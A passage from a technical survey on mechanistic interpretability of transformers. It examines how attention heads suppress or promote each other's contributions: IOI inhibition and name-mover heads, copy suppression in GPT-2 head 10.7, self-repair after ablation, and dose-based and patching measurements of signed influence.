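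Negative eigenvalues are even harder to interpret for attention scores. $W_{QK}$ compares two vectors rather than transforming one into another, so a negative eigenvalue does not invert anything. Adhikari found a balance of −0.65 for the query-key matrix of one head and called its attention dynamics inhibitory. But the negative trace means only that a vector's attention score with itself is negative when averaged over all directions, not that the head inhibits what other heads wrote.

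Counting negative eigenvalues tells one even less. A study by Migliarini found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues in one GPT-2 head were negative and suggested that they made the head suppress itself. The count referred to the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$, which determines the score that a vector gives itself. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) examined 9,512 heads in fourteen models and found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of this symmetric part were negative in every one. The paper proves that this follows from the way attention works. A short calculation shows why. With query $q = W_Q x$ and key $k = W_K x$ from the same vector $x$, the score is

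$$q \cdot k = \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert q + k \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert q - k \rVert^2$$

The quadratic form of a head with 64 dimensions is a sum of 64 squares minus 64 others. If the squares are independent, the form has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, so finding 33 negative ones among the 64 largest in magnitude is unremarkable. Because these counts are the same for every such head, only the sizes of the eigenvalues can distinguish one head from another.

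### Choosing a direction first

One can avoid averaging over directions by choosing a feature before measuring anything. Let $a$ be the direction that represents the feature where the earlier head reads it, and $b$ the direction of interest where the later head writes. The signed strength of the path is

$$b^\top W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\, a$$

If the earlier head copies everything and the later one inverts only the second direction, the result is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both the first direction and −1 when both are the second. So one pair of heads can have different signs for different features. Reversing the direction changes nothing when $a$ and $b$ are the same, but when they differ, the sign depends on which way each one points, so both need a fixed meaning. A token's output vector is a good choice for $b$, because a positive result then means a higher score for that token.

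Queries and keys allow a similar approach. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, and splits its attention scores by source. Since the score is linear in the query vector, it is a sum with one signed term for each earlier component, such as a head or a feed-forward block:

$$s = \sum_c x_c^\top W_{QK}\, k$$

Here $x_c$ is what component $c$ wrote at the attending position, and $k$ is the full stream vector at the position that receives attention. The paper then splits each $x_c$ into a part along a token's output vector and a part perpendicular to it. It splits $k$ in the same way, using the direction that the first feed-forward block writes. Each score becomes four signed terms, and one can check whether the part along the two chosen directions accounts for the head's attention.

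This split uses vectors from actual runs of the model, so it measures what passed between components on particular sentences, while the product of two OV matrices shows only what could pass. Both methods depend on choosing the right feature. If the model represents a name partly along some other direction, projecting onto the chosen direction can miss most of the interaction or give it the wrong sign.

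## Heads that suppress or promote what other heads wrote

In a few cases, researchers know which feature passes between two heads and whether the sign of the interaction comes from the later head's attention or from its OV matrix. For example, the inhibition heads in the IOI task act on another head's attention, while head 10.7 of GPT-2 small suppresses tokens through its own OV matrix.

### Suppression through attention

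In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by working backwards from the logits. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found large effects from only a few heads in the last layers. The name movers raised the correct name's logit relative to the other name's, and the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered it. The inhibition heads acted one step earlier, on the name movers' queries.

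In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the signal takes this route:

1. At the second "John", two duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. Two induction heads attend to the token after the first "John" and appear to supply the same information.
2. At the final "to", the inhibition heads attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy the position through their values.
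3. The copied signal enters the name movers' queries and lowers their match with the first "John".
4. The name movers attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name to the output.

Step 1 affects step 2 through V-composition, and step 2 affects step 3 through Q-composition. The suppression of "John" happens in the name movers' attention pattern. Their OV matrices copy whichever name they attend to, so no head in this chain has to directly lower a name's logit.

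Suppose a name mover attends only to "Mary" and the first "John" and scores them equally, so each gets an attention weight of 0.5. If the inhibition signal lowers the score for "John" by 2, the weights become 0.12 for "John" and 0.88 for "Mary". If the head raises each name's logit by ten times its attention weight, it adds 5 to each name without the signal, and 1.2 to "John" and 8.8 to "Mary" with it. Both contributions are still positive, and the one to "Mary" grows because the weights must add up to one.

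The inhibition heads lower the repeated name's logit at the final position only by making the name movers copy less of that name. The word "inhibition" is easy to misread as meaning that these heads act on the logit directly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes them as suppressing the logit.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the inhibition heads steer the name movers away from a name by signaling the name itself or its position. Both matter, but position matters more. When they patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal, the right name's lead fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% of that size. Merullo and colleagues later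 confirmed that position matters and located the signal in single components of the inhibition heads.

The circuit suggests that repeating both names should confuse the model. If an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes before the one in which John gives something away, GPT-2 small should detect two duplicates. In texts like this, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit. They also left parts of the chain unexplained, including why the inhibition heads attend where they do.

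### Suppression through the OV matrix

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names much as the name movers do, but their OV matrices lower the logit of the attended name instead of raising it. To measure copying, Wang and colleagues took the stream vector at a name, after the first feed-forward block, and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the OV matrix to test the two negative heads, the name was among the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

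Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the penalty when the model is confidently wrong. A year later, *Copy Suppression* explained head 10.7 more specifically, based on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head attends more to tokens that the model predicts more strongly, so the negative sign comes from the OV matrix alone.

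The paper tests both halves of this account on the weights. Let $M$ be the matrix of vectors that the first feed-forward block produces for each token in the vocabulary. The two matrices to examine are

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, M \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U\, W_{QK}\, M$$

Both matrices have one row and one column for every token. Ignoring normalisation, each entry of the first matrix gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends only to a given token. The diagonal entries therefore give the head's effect on the logit of the token it attends to. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%.

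Each entry of the second matrix gives the attention score between a position where the model predicts one token and a position that contains a second token. For 95.72% of tokens, the largest score in the row was on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might only have matched similar vectors. Replacing the predicted token's output vector with the vector for a token actually present made the diagonal stand out much less, which counts against that explanation.

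To find out how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism covers, the paper deletes everything else the head does. On the output side, it keeps only the part of each write that lowers the attended token's own logit. On the attention side, it keeps only the 5% of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the current position, and replaces what the head reads from the others with averages. The result is

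$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, which is zero if the predictions do not change. The numerator comes from the reduced head and the denominator from removing the head's direct effect altogether. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the effect. With only the output restriction the figure was 81.1%, and with only the attention restriction it was 95.2%.

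The 76.9% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the test keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens it retains. It shows that the head mostly acts on strongly predicted tokens but doesn't explain how strongly the head attends to them. Also restricting the queries to the output vectors of tokens recovered less of the effect, so the head must respond to other directions too. The figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, though most of its influence on the loss is direct.

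The paper's sample of completions also supports the account. It was drawn from the 5% of completions where head 10.7 had the greatest effect, and that 5% produces half of the head's reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a token from the text, the head attended strongly to that token, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

Why models develop such heads is less clear. In the paper's measurements, head 10.7 makes predictions less confident and reduces overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite. The paper also says the model becomes underconfident without the head's direct effect, which conflicts with the measurements, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more confident. The measurements fit the idea that the head hedges the model's predictions, but the paper treats hedging as one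 of several possible explanations. Another is that such heads form to correct naive copying by earlier heads.

The same test on the weights of GPT-2 medium identified two heads, both among that model's three most negative heads on the IOI task. The paper also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

### Promotion and the four combinations of signs

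When a previous-token head feeds an induction head, it raises the induction head's attention to a token, and the induction head's OV matrix copies that token, so both effects are positive. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also described heads that have the same attention pattern but lower the attended token's score. *Copy Suppression* found that head 10.7 does this more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small, even on repeated sequences of random tokens.

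The later head's attention can rise or fall and its OV matrix can copy or invert, which gives four combinations. GPT-2 small has an example of each:

| Earlier head | Later head | Later head's attention | Later head's OV matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Induction head | Rises | Copies | More support for the token |
| Inhibition head | Name mover | Falls | Copies | Less support for the repeated name |
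| Name mover | Head 10.7 | Rises | Inverts | More suppression of the copied name |
| Head 10.7 | Head 11.10 | Falls | Inverts | Less suppression of the same token |

In the last row, head 10.7 has already lowered the prediction that head 11.10 responds to, so head 11.10 has less to suppress. Name movers also reduce how much backup name movers attend to a name, and this effect belongs with the second row.

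The sign of an interaction depends on the whole path, so one head can take part in both promotion and suppression. Induction heads normally promote the token they attend to, but in the IOI circuit the inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a position signal and make the name movers attend less to that position.

### Which compositions a small model needs

Adhikari trained attention-only models on a symbolic version of the IOI task with six names and 60 possible sequences. With a single head, the model gave each of the two names in a sequence a probability of about one half. With two heads in one layer, the model solved the task perfectly by adding the heads' outputs, so the task doesn't require composition.

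Adhikari then trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, and subtracted the first head's output from the second head's queries, values or keys, one at a time. The last column is based on the assumption that the intact model solved all 60 sequences.

| Route removed | Fall in accuracy | Sequences lost |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% | 60 |
| Values | about 93% | 56 |
| Keys | about 27% | 16 |

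The abstract attributes composition in this model mainly to queries and keys, but these results point to queries and values. The inhibition chain in GPT-2 small also relies on queries and values. Without the query or value route, the model did far worse than the 50% it would get by guessing between the two names, so the ablation probably steered the second head towards the wrong name as well as depriving it of information. The figures therefore show that the second head depends on these routes, but not the sign of either one.

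Adhikari suggests that composition is easier to train than two separate heads in one layer. The comparison is not quite even, because each head has eight dimensions in the two-layer model but only four in the one-layer model.

### How common opposition is

Only two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads strongly lower the logit of the correct name in the IOI task. Other models also have heads that lower particular logits. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a model that solves a digit-placement puzzle has heads that each cover a few rows or columns. They lower the logits of digits already present there and raise the logits of missing digits. For a head that covers three columns, the difference was about 1.4 logits. These heads apply a rule of the puzzle and don't necessarily counteract what another head wrote.

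Promotion can also lead to wrong answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) attributes many wrong answers about negation to attention in late layers that promotes simple shortcuts, although other components process the negation correctly.

A head's sign can also vary with the input. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a transformer classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to manipulate a language model. They multiplied each head's direct effect on the verdict by its share of the residual stream. Among harmless prompts that the classifier labelled correctly, head 11.6 was the strongest head in both directions, pushing some prompts towards "injection" and others towards "benign". The method projects all layers onto the final output direction, and they acknowledge that this is less accurate for earlier layers.

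The broadest count comes from Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*. It covers 18 models, six that Oskin trained and twelve from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters. Its components are much smaller than heads: single feed-forward units and single channels within a head, of which GPT-2 small has 64 per head. (These channels are entries of a head's value vector, unlike the blocks of the stream in Kerce and Fox's model.) The contribution of component $u$ to the logit of token $t$ is

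$$\kappa_u = a_u \left\langle c_u,\; \gamma \odot \frac{U_t - \bar{U}}{\rho} \right\rangle$$

Here $a_u$ is the component's activation, $c_u$ is the vector it writes, and $U_t$ is the token's output vector. Oskin subtracts an average $\bar{U}$ from $U_t$. The gain $\gamma$ and the size $\rho$ of the final stream account for normalisation.

The supporting mass is the sum of the positive contributions, and the opposing mass is the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. The introduction and method section show that the opposing mass is a median of seven times the net, which is support minus opposition. Support is therefore larger than opposition, because if opposition is 7 and the net is 1, support is 8. The abstract's wording can suggest the reverse, since it compares opposition with "the mass carrying the prediction" instead of the net. In the model that Oskin studied most closely, opposition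 was twenty times the net, so the ratio of support to opposition was 21 to 20.

This near-balance strongly affects how many components seem to matter. Of the 46,080 components in that model, the strongest 53 add up to 90% of the net contribution. It takes 11,974 to reach 90% of the supporting contributions alone, and 23,971 to reach 90% of the total when sign is ignored.

The figure of seven cannot be applied to heads, because contributions from a head's channels may cancel before the head writes anything. The split into channels is also partly arbitrary. Suppose two channels each contribute 0.5 to a logit, with values (1, 1) and output weights (0.5, 0.5). The value and output matrices can be changed so that the values become (1, −1) and the weights (1.5, 0.5), which makes the contributions 1.5 and −0.5. The head still adds 1 to the logit, but one channel now lowers it by 0.5. Feed-forward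 units, which make up four-fifths of the components in Oskin's main model, cannot be re-split this way because a nonlinear function comes between their two matrices.

Oskin also tested whether the opposition targets particular tokens, using pairs of positions with the same last four tokens but different confident predictions. At each position, the token predicted at the other position faced no more opposition relative to its support than another plausible token did. It still received a positive net contribution in at least 95% of pairs, but the winning token received a larger one, by a median of three to five logits.

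Oskin concludes that models have no circuits that single out a losing token for suppression. This is compatible with the findings about head 10.7, even though the comparison includes GPT-2 small. That head acts on any strongly predicted token that has already occurred, so it could suppress the losing token and the plausible alternative equally. The head's output also comes from 64 channels, which the test treats as separate components.

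Oskin interprets the opposing mass as a by-product of moving and organising information in the stream. In support, a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for 74% of what a layer adds in the main model. This figure is the square root of the share of squared length, which is only about 55%. The result also covers a layer's whole update, so it does not show that the opposing contributions in particular come from this process.

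Oskin acknowledges other limits of the count. It covers only predictions to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3, and it overstates the contribution of later layers compared with the effect of removing their components. It also includes only direct effects on the output, so it omits the inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' attention.

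## Measuring signed influence by intervention

To find out how one component changes what another does, one has to change an upstream signal and measure how a downstream component's contribution to the answer responds. The signed influence of component $c$ on a later component $r$ is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{change in the contribution of } r}{\text{change in the signal from } c}$$

If the signal falls from 1 to 0.5 and the later component's contribution rises from −2 to −1.5 logits, the influence is 0.5 divided by −0.5, or −1. The sign does not depend on whether the later component helps or hurts the right answer, so a head that supports the right answer is a counterweight if it contributes less when the upstream signal is stronger.

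### Path patching

Path patching tests one connection at a time. In the version that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit, one chooses a sending head and one or more receivers, such as the queries of the name movers, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and record the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sending head's output from the altered sentence, while holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record what the receivers would compute from this stream.
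3. Run the original sentence a last time with the receivers set to the recorded values, and let everything after them respond. The change in the right name's lead measures the path.

Feed-forward blocks and normalisation can change in step 2, so the path from one head to another includes any detour through feed-forward blocks and excludes only detours through other heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues, generalises the procedure to state which parts of a model produce a behaviour. As the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, their version handles any number of paths and treats the network as an arbitrary graph of computations.

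The sign of the result describes the effect on the final answer, which depends on all the components after the receivers as well as the receivers themselves. The result also comes from a single replacement, so it doesn't show what a signal of half the strength would do.

### Why ablation misleads

Ablation is hard to interpret because the rest of the model can change in response. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, the backup name movers took over some of the copying, and the negative name movers suppressed the correct name less.

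McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and measured two effects of each layer on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect includes only the contribution of the layer's own output. The total effect is the change in the logit from replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement can also disrupt later layers.

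In the cases that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more. They called this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, the two changes together offset about 70% of the lost contribution.

Wang and colleagues suspected that such backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and also has them, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect, though it may have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

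To explain the effect, McGrath and colleagues compare a later component that always erases the upstream signal with one that acts only if the signal is missing. The table below adds a third, which subtracts the signal from a constant level of support. The upstream signal $x$ is normally 1.

| Later component | Contribution at $x = 1$ | At $x = 0.5$ | At $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erases the signal: $-x$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
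| Constant support minus the signal: $1 - x$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Switches on when the signal is not intact | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the signal raises the contribution by 1 in all three cases. The erasing component can be identified because it already works against the signal in the normal run. The other two behave identically when the signal is intact and when it is gone, so telling them apart requires an intermediate signal value, which ablation does not include.

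Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on general text instead of a single task. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair. The amount varied so much from token to token that for some heads the direct effect hardly predicted the result of ablation, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism is unlikely, and they identified two.

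In the first mechanism, no component changes what it writes. Removing a head usually makes the final stream smaller, so the last normalisation step divides everything by a smaller number and all remaining logits grow. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The smaller divisor adds 0.3 to the original logit, and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale can therefore hide more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160m on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output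 with outputs from other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros.

They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. In their summary they describe this as possibly 30% of the self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, because the raw values were too extreme, and they treat the result as a rough indication.

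The other mechanism, anti-erasure, is a real interaction between components. Suppose an earlier component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by adding $-0.7x$. Ablating the earlier component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the self-repair is $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda found this pattern in single feed-forward units. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most responsive of the last block's 11,008 units made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. However, they chose that unit separately for each token after seeing every unit's response, which exaggerates how concentrated the response is. They estimate that about 40% of the units shift slightly, in both directions, and that these shifts largely cancel out.

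### A dose instead of a deletion

Ahmad and colleagues replace ablation with a scale that has intermediate values. They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers and call the upstream component that carries the answer the core. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the core's values on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ its value on the partner prompt minus its value on the current one. They then set the core to

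$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

At a dose $\lambda$ of +1, the core has its normal value; at 0, it carries no information about which answer is right; and at −1, it has its value on the partner prompt.

Any ablation that sets the core to a fixed value $v$ corresponds to a dose of $2(m - v)/\Delta$. If the core's value is 6 on one prompt and 2 on the other, then $m$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4. Setting the core to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the signal twice as far past the neutral point as swapping the two prompts would. Setting it to an average of 5 gives a dose of +0.5, which leaves half the signal in place. Both ablations could be described as removing the component, but they change the signal by very different amounts.

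To measure a downstream component $r$ at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. They set the core to dose $\lambda$ on the current prompt and record the lead of the right answer.
2. They do the same on the partner prompt, where the dose refers to the partner's own answer, and record the value of $r$.
3. They run the current prompt again with the core still at dose $\lambda$ and $r$ set to the recorded value. The fall in the lead is the contribution $E_r(\lambda)$.

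The core has the same value in both runs on the current prompt, so its own direct effect cancels. The result includes whatever $r$ does through later components, which direct logit attribution would miss. Ahmad and colleagues find that for doses between −1 and +1 it closely follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The intercept $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the component's contribution from information that did not come from the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is the signed influence. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay.

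A short derivation shows where the two terms come from. Suppose $r$ responds to the core's value $a$ as $\alpha + \beta a$ on the current prompt and as $\alpha' + \beta a$ on the partner, and each unit of its response adds $w$ to the lead. The core's value is $m - \lambda\Delta/2$ on the current prompt and $m + \lambda\Delta/2$ on the partner, so

$$E_r(\lambda) = w(\alpha - \alpha') - w\beta\Delta\,\lambda$$

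A good fit to the law is weaker evidence of a linear response than it seems. Any component that responds linearly follows the law, but most smooth responses also look nearly linear over a short enough range. The design also can't detect a term in the response proportional to $(a - m)^2$. The core is equally far from the midpoint on both prompts, so this term is the same on both and cancels in the subtraction.

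Ahmad and colleagues first tested the law on true-or-false questions in the four larger models. In each model, the core was one or two feed-forward units that carried slightly more than half of the total effect. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These directions were mostly feed-forward units, but 18 came from attention heads, and 16 of those were counterweights. The proportions are weak evidence about models in general, because the researchers had selected directions whose output weights pointed to words for truth or falsehood.

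### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues tested attention heads using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and 300 pairs of IOI sentences in which the two names swap places. Ten heads of the published circuit are in layers 10 and 11, where a change to the core can affect them.

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Slope $\gamma$ | Standard error | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | 0.021 | yes |
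| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | 0.010 | yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | 0.006 | yes |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | 0.005 | yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | 0.012 | yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | 0.025 | no |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | 0.002 | yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | 0.007 | yes |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | 0.007 | no |
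| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | 0.006 | no |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope. Its contribution rises by 0.886 logits when the dose moves from +1 to 0, and by the same amount again when the dose moves from 0 to −1. As *Copy Suppression* would predict, head 10.7 has less to suppress when the name movers' signal weakens.

Every slope is negative, but this is less surprising than it looks. Wang and colleagues identified the backup name movers by their contribution after ablating the name movers, so seven of the ten heads were in the sample because they are active when the core is missing. Head 10.0, the remaining name mover, is more informative. It copies the right name but contributes slightly less when the two earlier name movers are active.

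Heads 10.6 and 10.1 have slopes too close to zero to count. Head 11.10 fails instead because its contribution first falls and then rises as the dose decreases. The core affects it by two routes with opposite signs. When the name movers' signal weakens, head 11.10 has a weaker prediction to suppress, but head 10.7 also suppresses that prediction less, which leaves more for head 11.10 to suppress. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 together with the name movers, head 11.10's response became almost linear. The variation explained by the line rose from 41% to 97%, and the slope went from −0.070 to −0.270. (Their table of heads gives the starting slope as −0.035.) Influence measured on one pair of heads can therefore be close to zero because two strong routes cancel.

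The count of seven depends on the analysis. Under the reference convention the paper uses for the larger models, all ten heads pass. Leaving out the normal run at dose +1 has a different effect: two of the downstream heads no longer pass, and head 8.10 now passes, even though it comes before the core and cannot read the core's output. These choices hardly matter for head 10.7, because its slope is much larger than its error, but the small slopes of the backup heads are less certain.

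Ahmad and colleagues tested the lines at doses of +0.5 and −0.5, which they had not used for fitting, and in GPT-2 small the predictions were typically within a quarter of a standard error. Both doses lie between fitted ones, so accurate predictions there show that the response is smooth, but not that it is linear. In the larger models, a parabola and straight segments joining neighbouring measurements both predicted the new points better than the line did. At doses beyond −1 the responses level off, so the slope doesn't predict the effects of stronger interventions.

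### The route through the queries

To find out how the influence reaches the ten heads, Ahmad and colleagues computed the composition score between the name movers' output and each head's queries, keys and values. They then compared the scores with the sizes of the slopes.

| Input of the later head | Rank correlation with the size of $\gamma$ |
|---|---|
| Queries | 0.818 |
| Keys | −0.249 |
| Values | −0.261 |

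Only the correlation for queries is distinguishable from chance. It rises to 0.917 without head 11.10, whose slope depends on an intermediate head. Ten heads are too few to predict another head's slope from these scores, and composition scores have no sign. In the larger models too, alignment between weights was related to the size of the slope, but only intervention showed whether a component was a counterweight or a relay.

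If this result is right, explanations based only on value and output projections miss an essential part of the interaction. The name movers make head 10.7 attend more strongly through its queries, which its OV matrix does not show. Multiplying the OV matrices of heads 9.9 and 10.7 would describe a different route, in which head 10.7 receives the name movers' output through its values. The same limit applies to Kerce and Fox's routing tables, which leave out queries and keys.

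However, the IOI task itself favours influence through queries. The name movers write the name at the last position of the sentence, where later heads compute their queries for the answer. These later heads take keys and values from all positions, but they mostly attend to the earlier names, which information written at the last position cannot reach. Keys and values could matter more on a task where the upstream head writes at a position that later heads attend to, as values do in the link from duplicate token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9.

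### Interaction terms in patching

Even without self-repair, the effect of patching a component can depend on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate out this dependence. One can patch a component in two ways. Noising runs the model on the clean sentence and gives the component its value from a corrupted one, and denoising runs the corrupted sentence and restores the component's clean value. Let $Y_{11}$ be the lead of the right answer in the clean run and $Y_{00}$ the lead in the corrupted run. $Y_{10}$ is the lead when only the component has its clean value, and $Y_{01}$ the lead when only everything else is clean. Then

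$$\underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{01}}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y_{10} - Y_{00}}_{\text{denoising}} + \underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}}_{\text{interaction}}$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. Most studies use noising, so their scores include the interaction but don't separate it from the rest of the effect.

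An example model has two heads, whose signals $M$ and $B$ are 1 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows the results of patching the head with signal $M$ under three rules for the right answer's lead.

| Lead of the right answer | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{00}$ | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M + B$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
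| $M + B - 0.7MB$ | 1.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 |
| $MB$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising and denoising give the same result when the effects of the two heads simply add. When the heads largely duplicate each other, noising either one alone makes it look unimportant. When the answer requires both heads, denoising only one has no effect.

A negative interaction is not the same thing as a counterweight. In Rushing and Nanda's example of a component that adds $x$ and a later one that adds $-0.7x$, the net effect is $0.3x$ whether one uses noising or denoising. The later component is a strong counterweight, and the self-repair is $0.7x$, but the interaction is zero because everything is linear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth output, the interaction can be no larger than

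$$\lVert \delta_M \rVert\, \lVert \delta_B \rVert\, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert$$

where $\delta_M$ is the difference between the component's outputs on the two sentences, $\delta_B$ is the same difference for everything that bypasses it, and the last factor measures how curved the rest of the network is.

The choice of corrupted sentence therefore matters a lot. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the heads' noising and denoising effects was 0.92 when the corrupted sentence only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it had three different names and no repetition. Ahmad and colleagues used swapped names, so their slopes come from the setting where interactions are small.

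Vaidyanathan and colleagues found large interactions across 1,000 sentence pairs in which the corrupted sentence had three different names. Denoising name mover 9.9 has an effect of 2.575 logits, the largest of any head. The interaction is −2.281, so noising the head has an effect of only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Duplicate token, previous-token and induction heads show the opposite pattern. Denoising one of them has almost no effect, because the corrupted sentence has no repeated name for the rest of the circuit to use. Nearly all of their effect under noising is interaction. Under denoising, the two negative name movers have effects of −0.8 and −1.6, which the rest of the clean run partly offsets.

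Groups of heads interact as well. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 logits to the lead when the circuit is intact, but reduce it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. This is the reverse of self-repair, since the remaining heads make the damage worse.

### Standing opposition or response to a loss

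Ahmad and colleagues conclude that downstream components oppose the core all the time, and that self-repair happens because ablating the core removes this opposition, not because the components react to damage. Head 10.7 fits this account well. It lowers the correct name's logit in the normal run, and its opposition shrinks steadily as the signal shrinks, with no sign of a threshold between +1 and −1.

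The account could also explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. Replacing the core's output with its output on a randomly chosen prompt gives a dose near +1 if that prompt has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite answer, so a component with a constant slope can seem to respond erratically. This explanation works best for tasks with two possible answers, but Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on general text, where there is no natural partner prompt from which to calculate a dose.

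Normalisation accounted for little of the change in the larger models. It could explain at most 4.5% for three units that Ahmad and colleagues checked. They point out that this does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't shrink the residual stream as deleting it usually does.

The backup name movers are harder to explain as standing opposition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured by noising how much each head contributes before and after ablating all the name movers, and their results can be set beside the slopes from the dose experiment:

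| Head | Slope $\gamma$ | Contribution before | Contribution after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −0.886 | −1.25 | 0.27 | 1.52 |
| 11.2 | −0.127 | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

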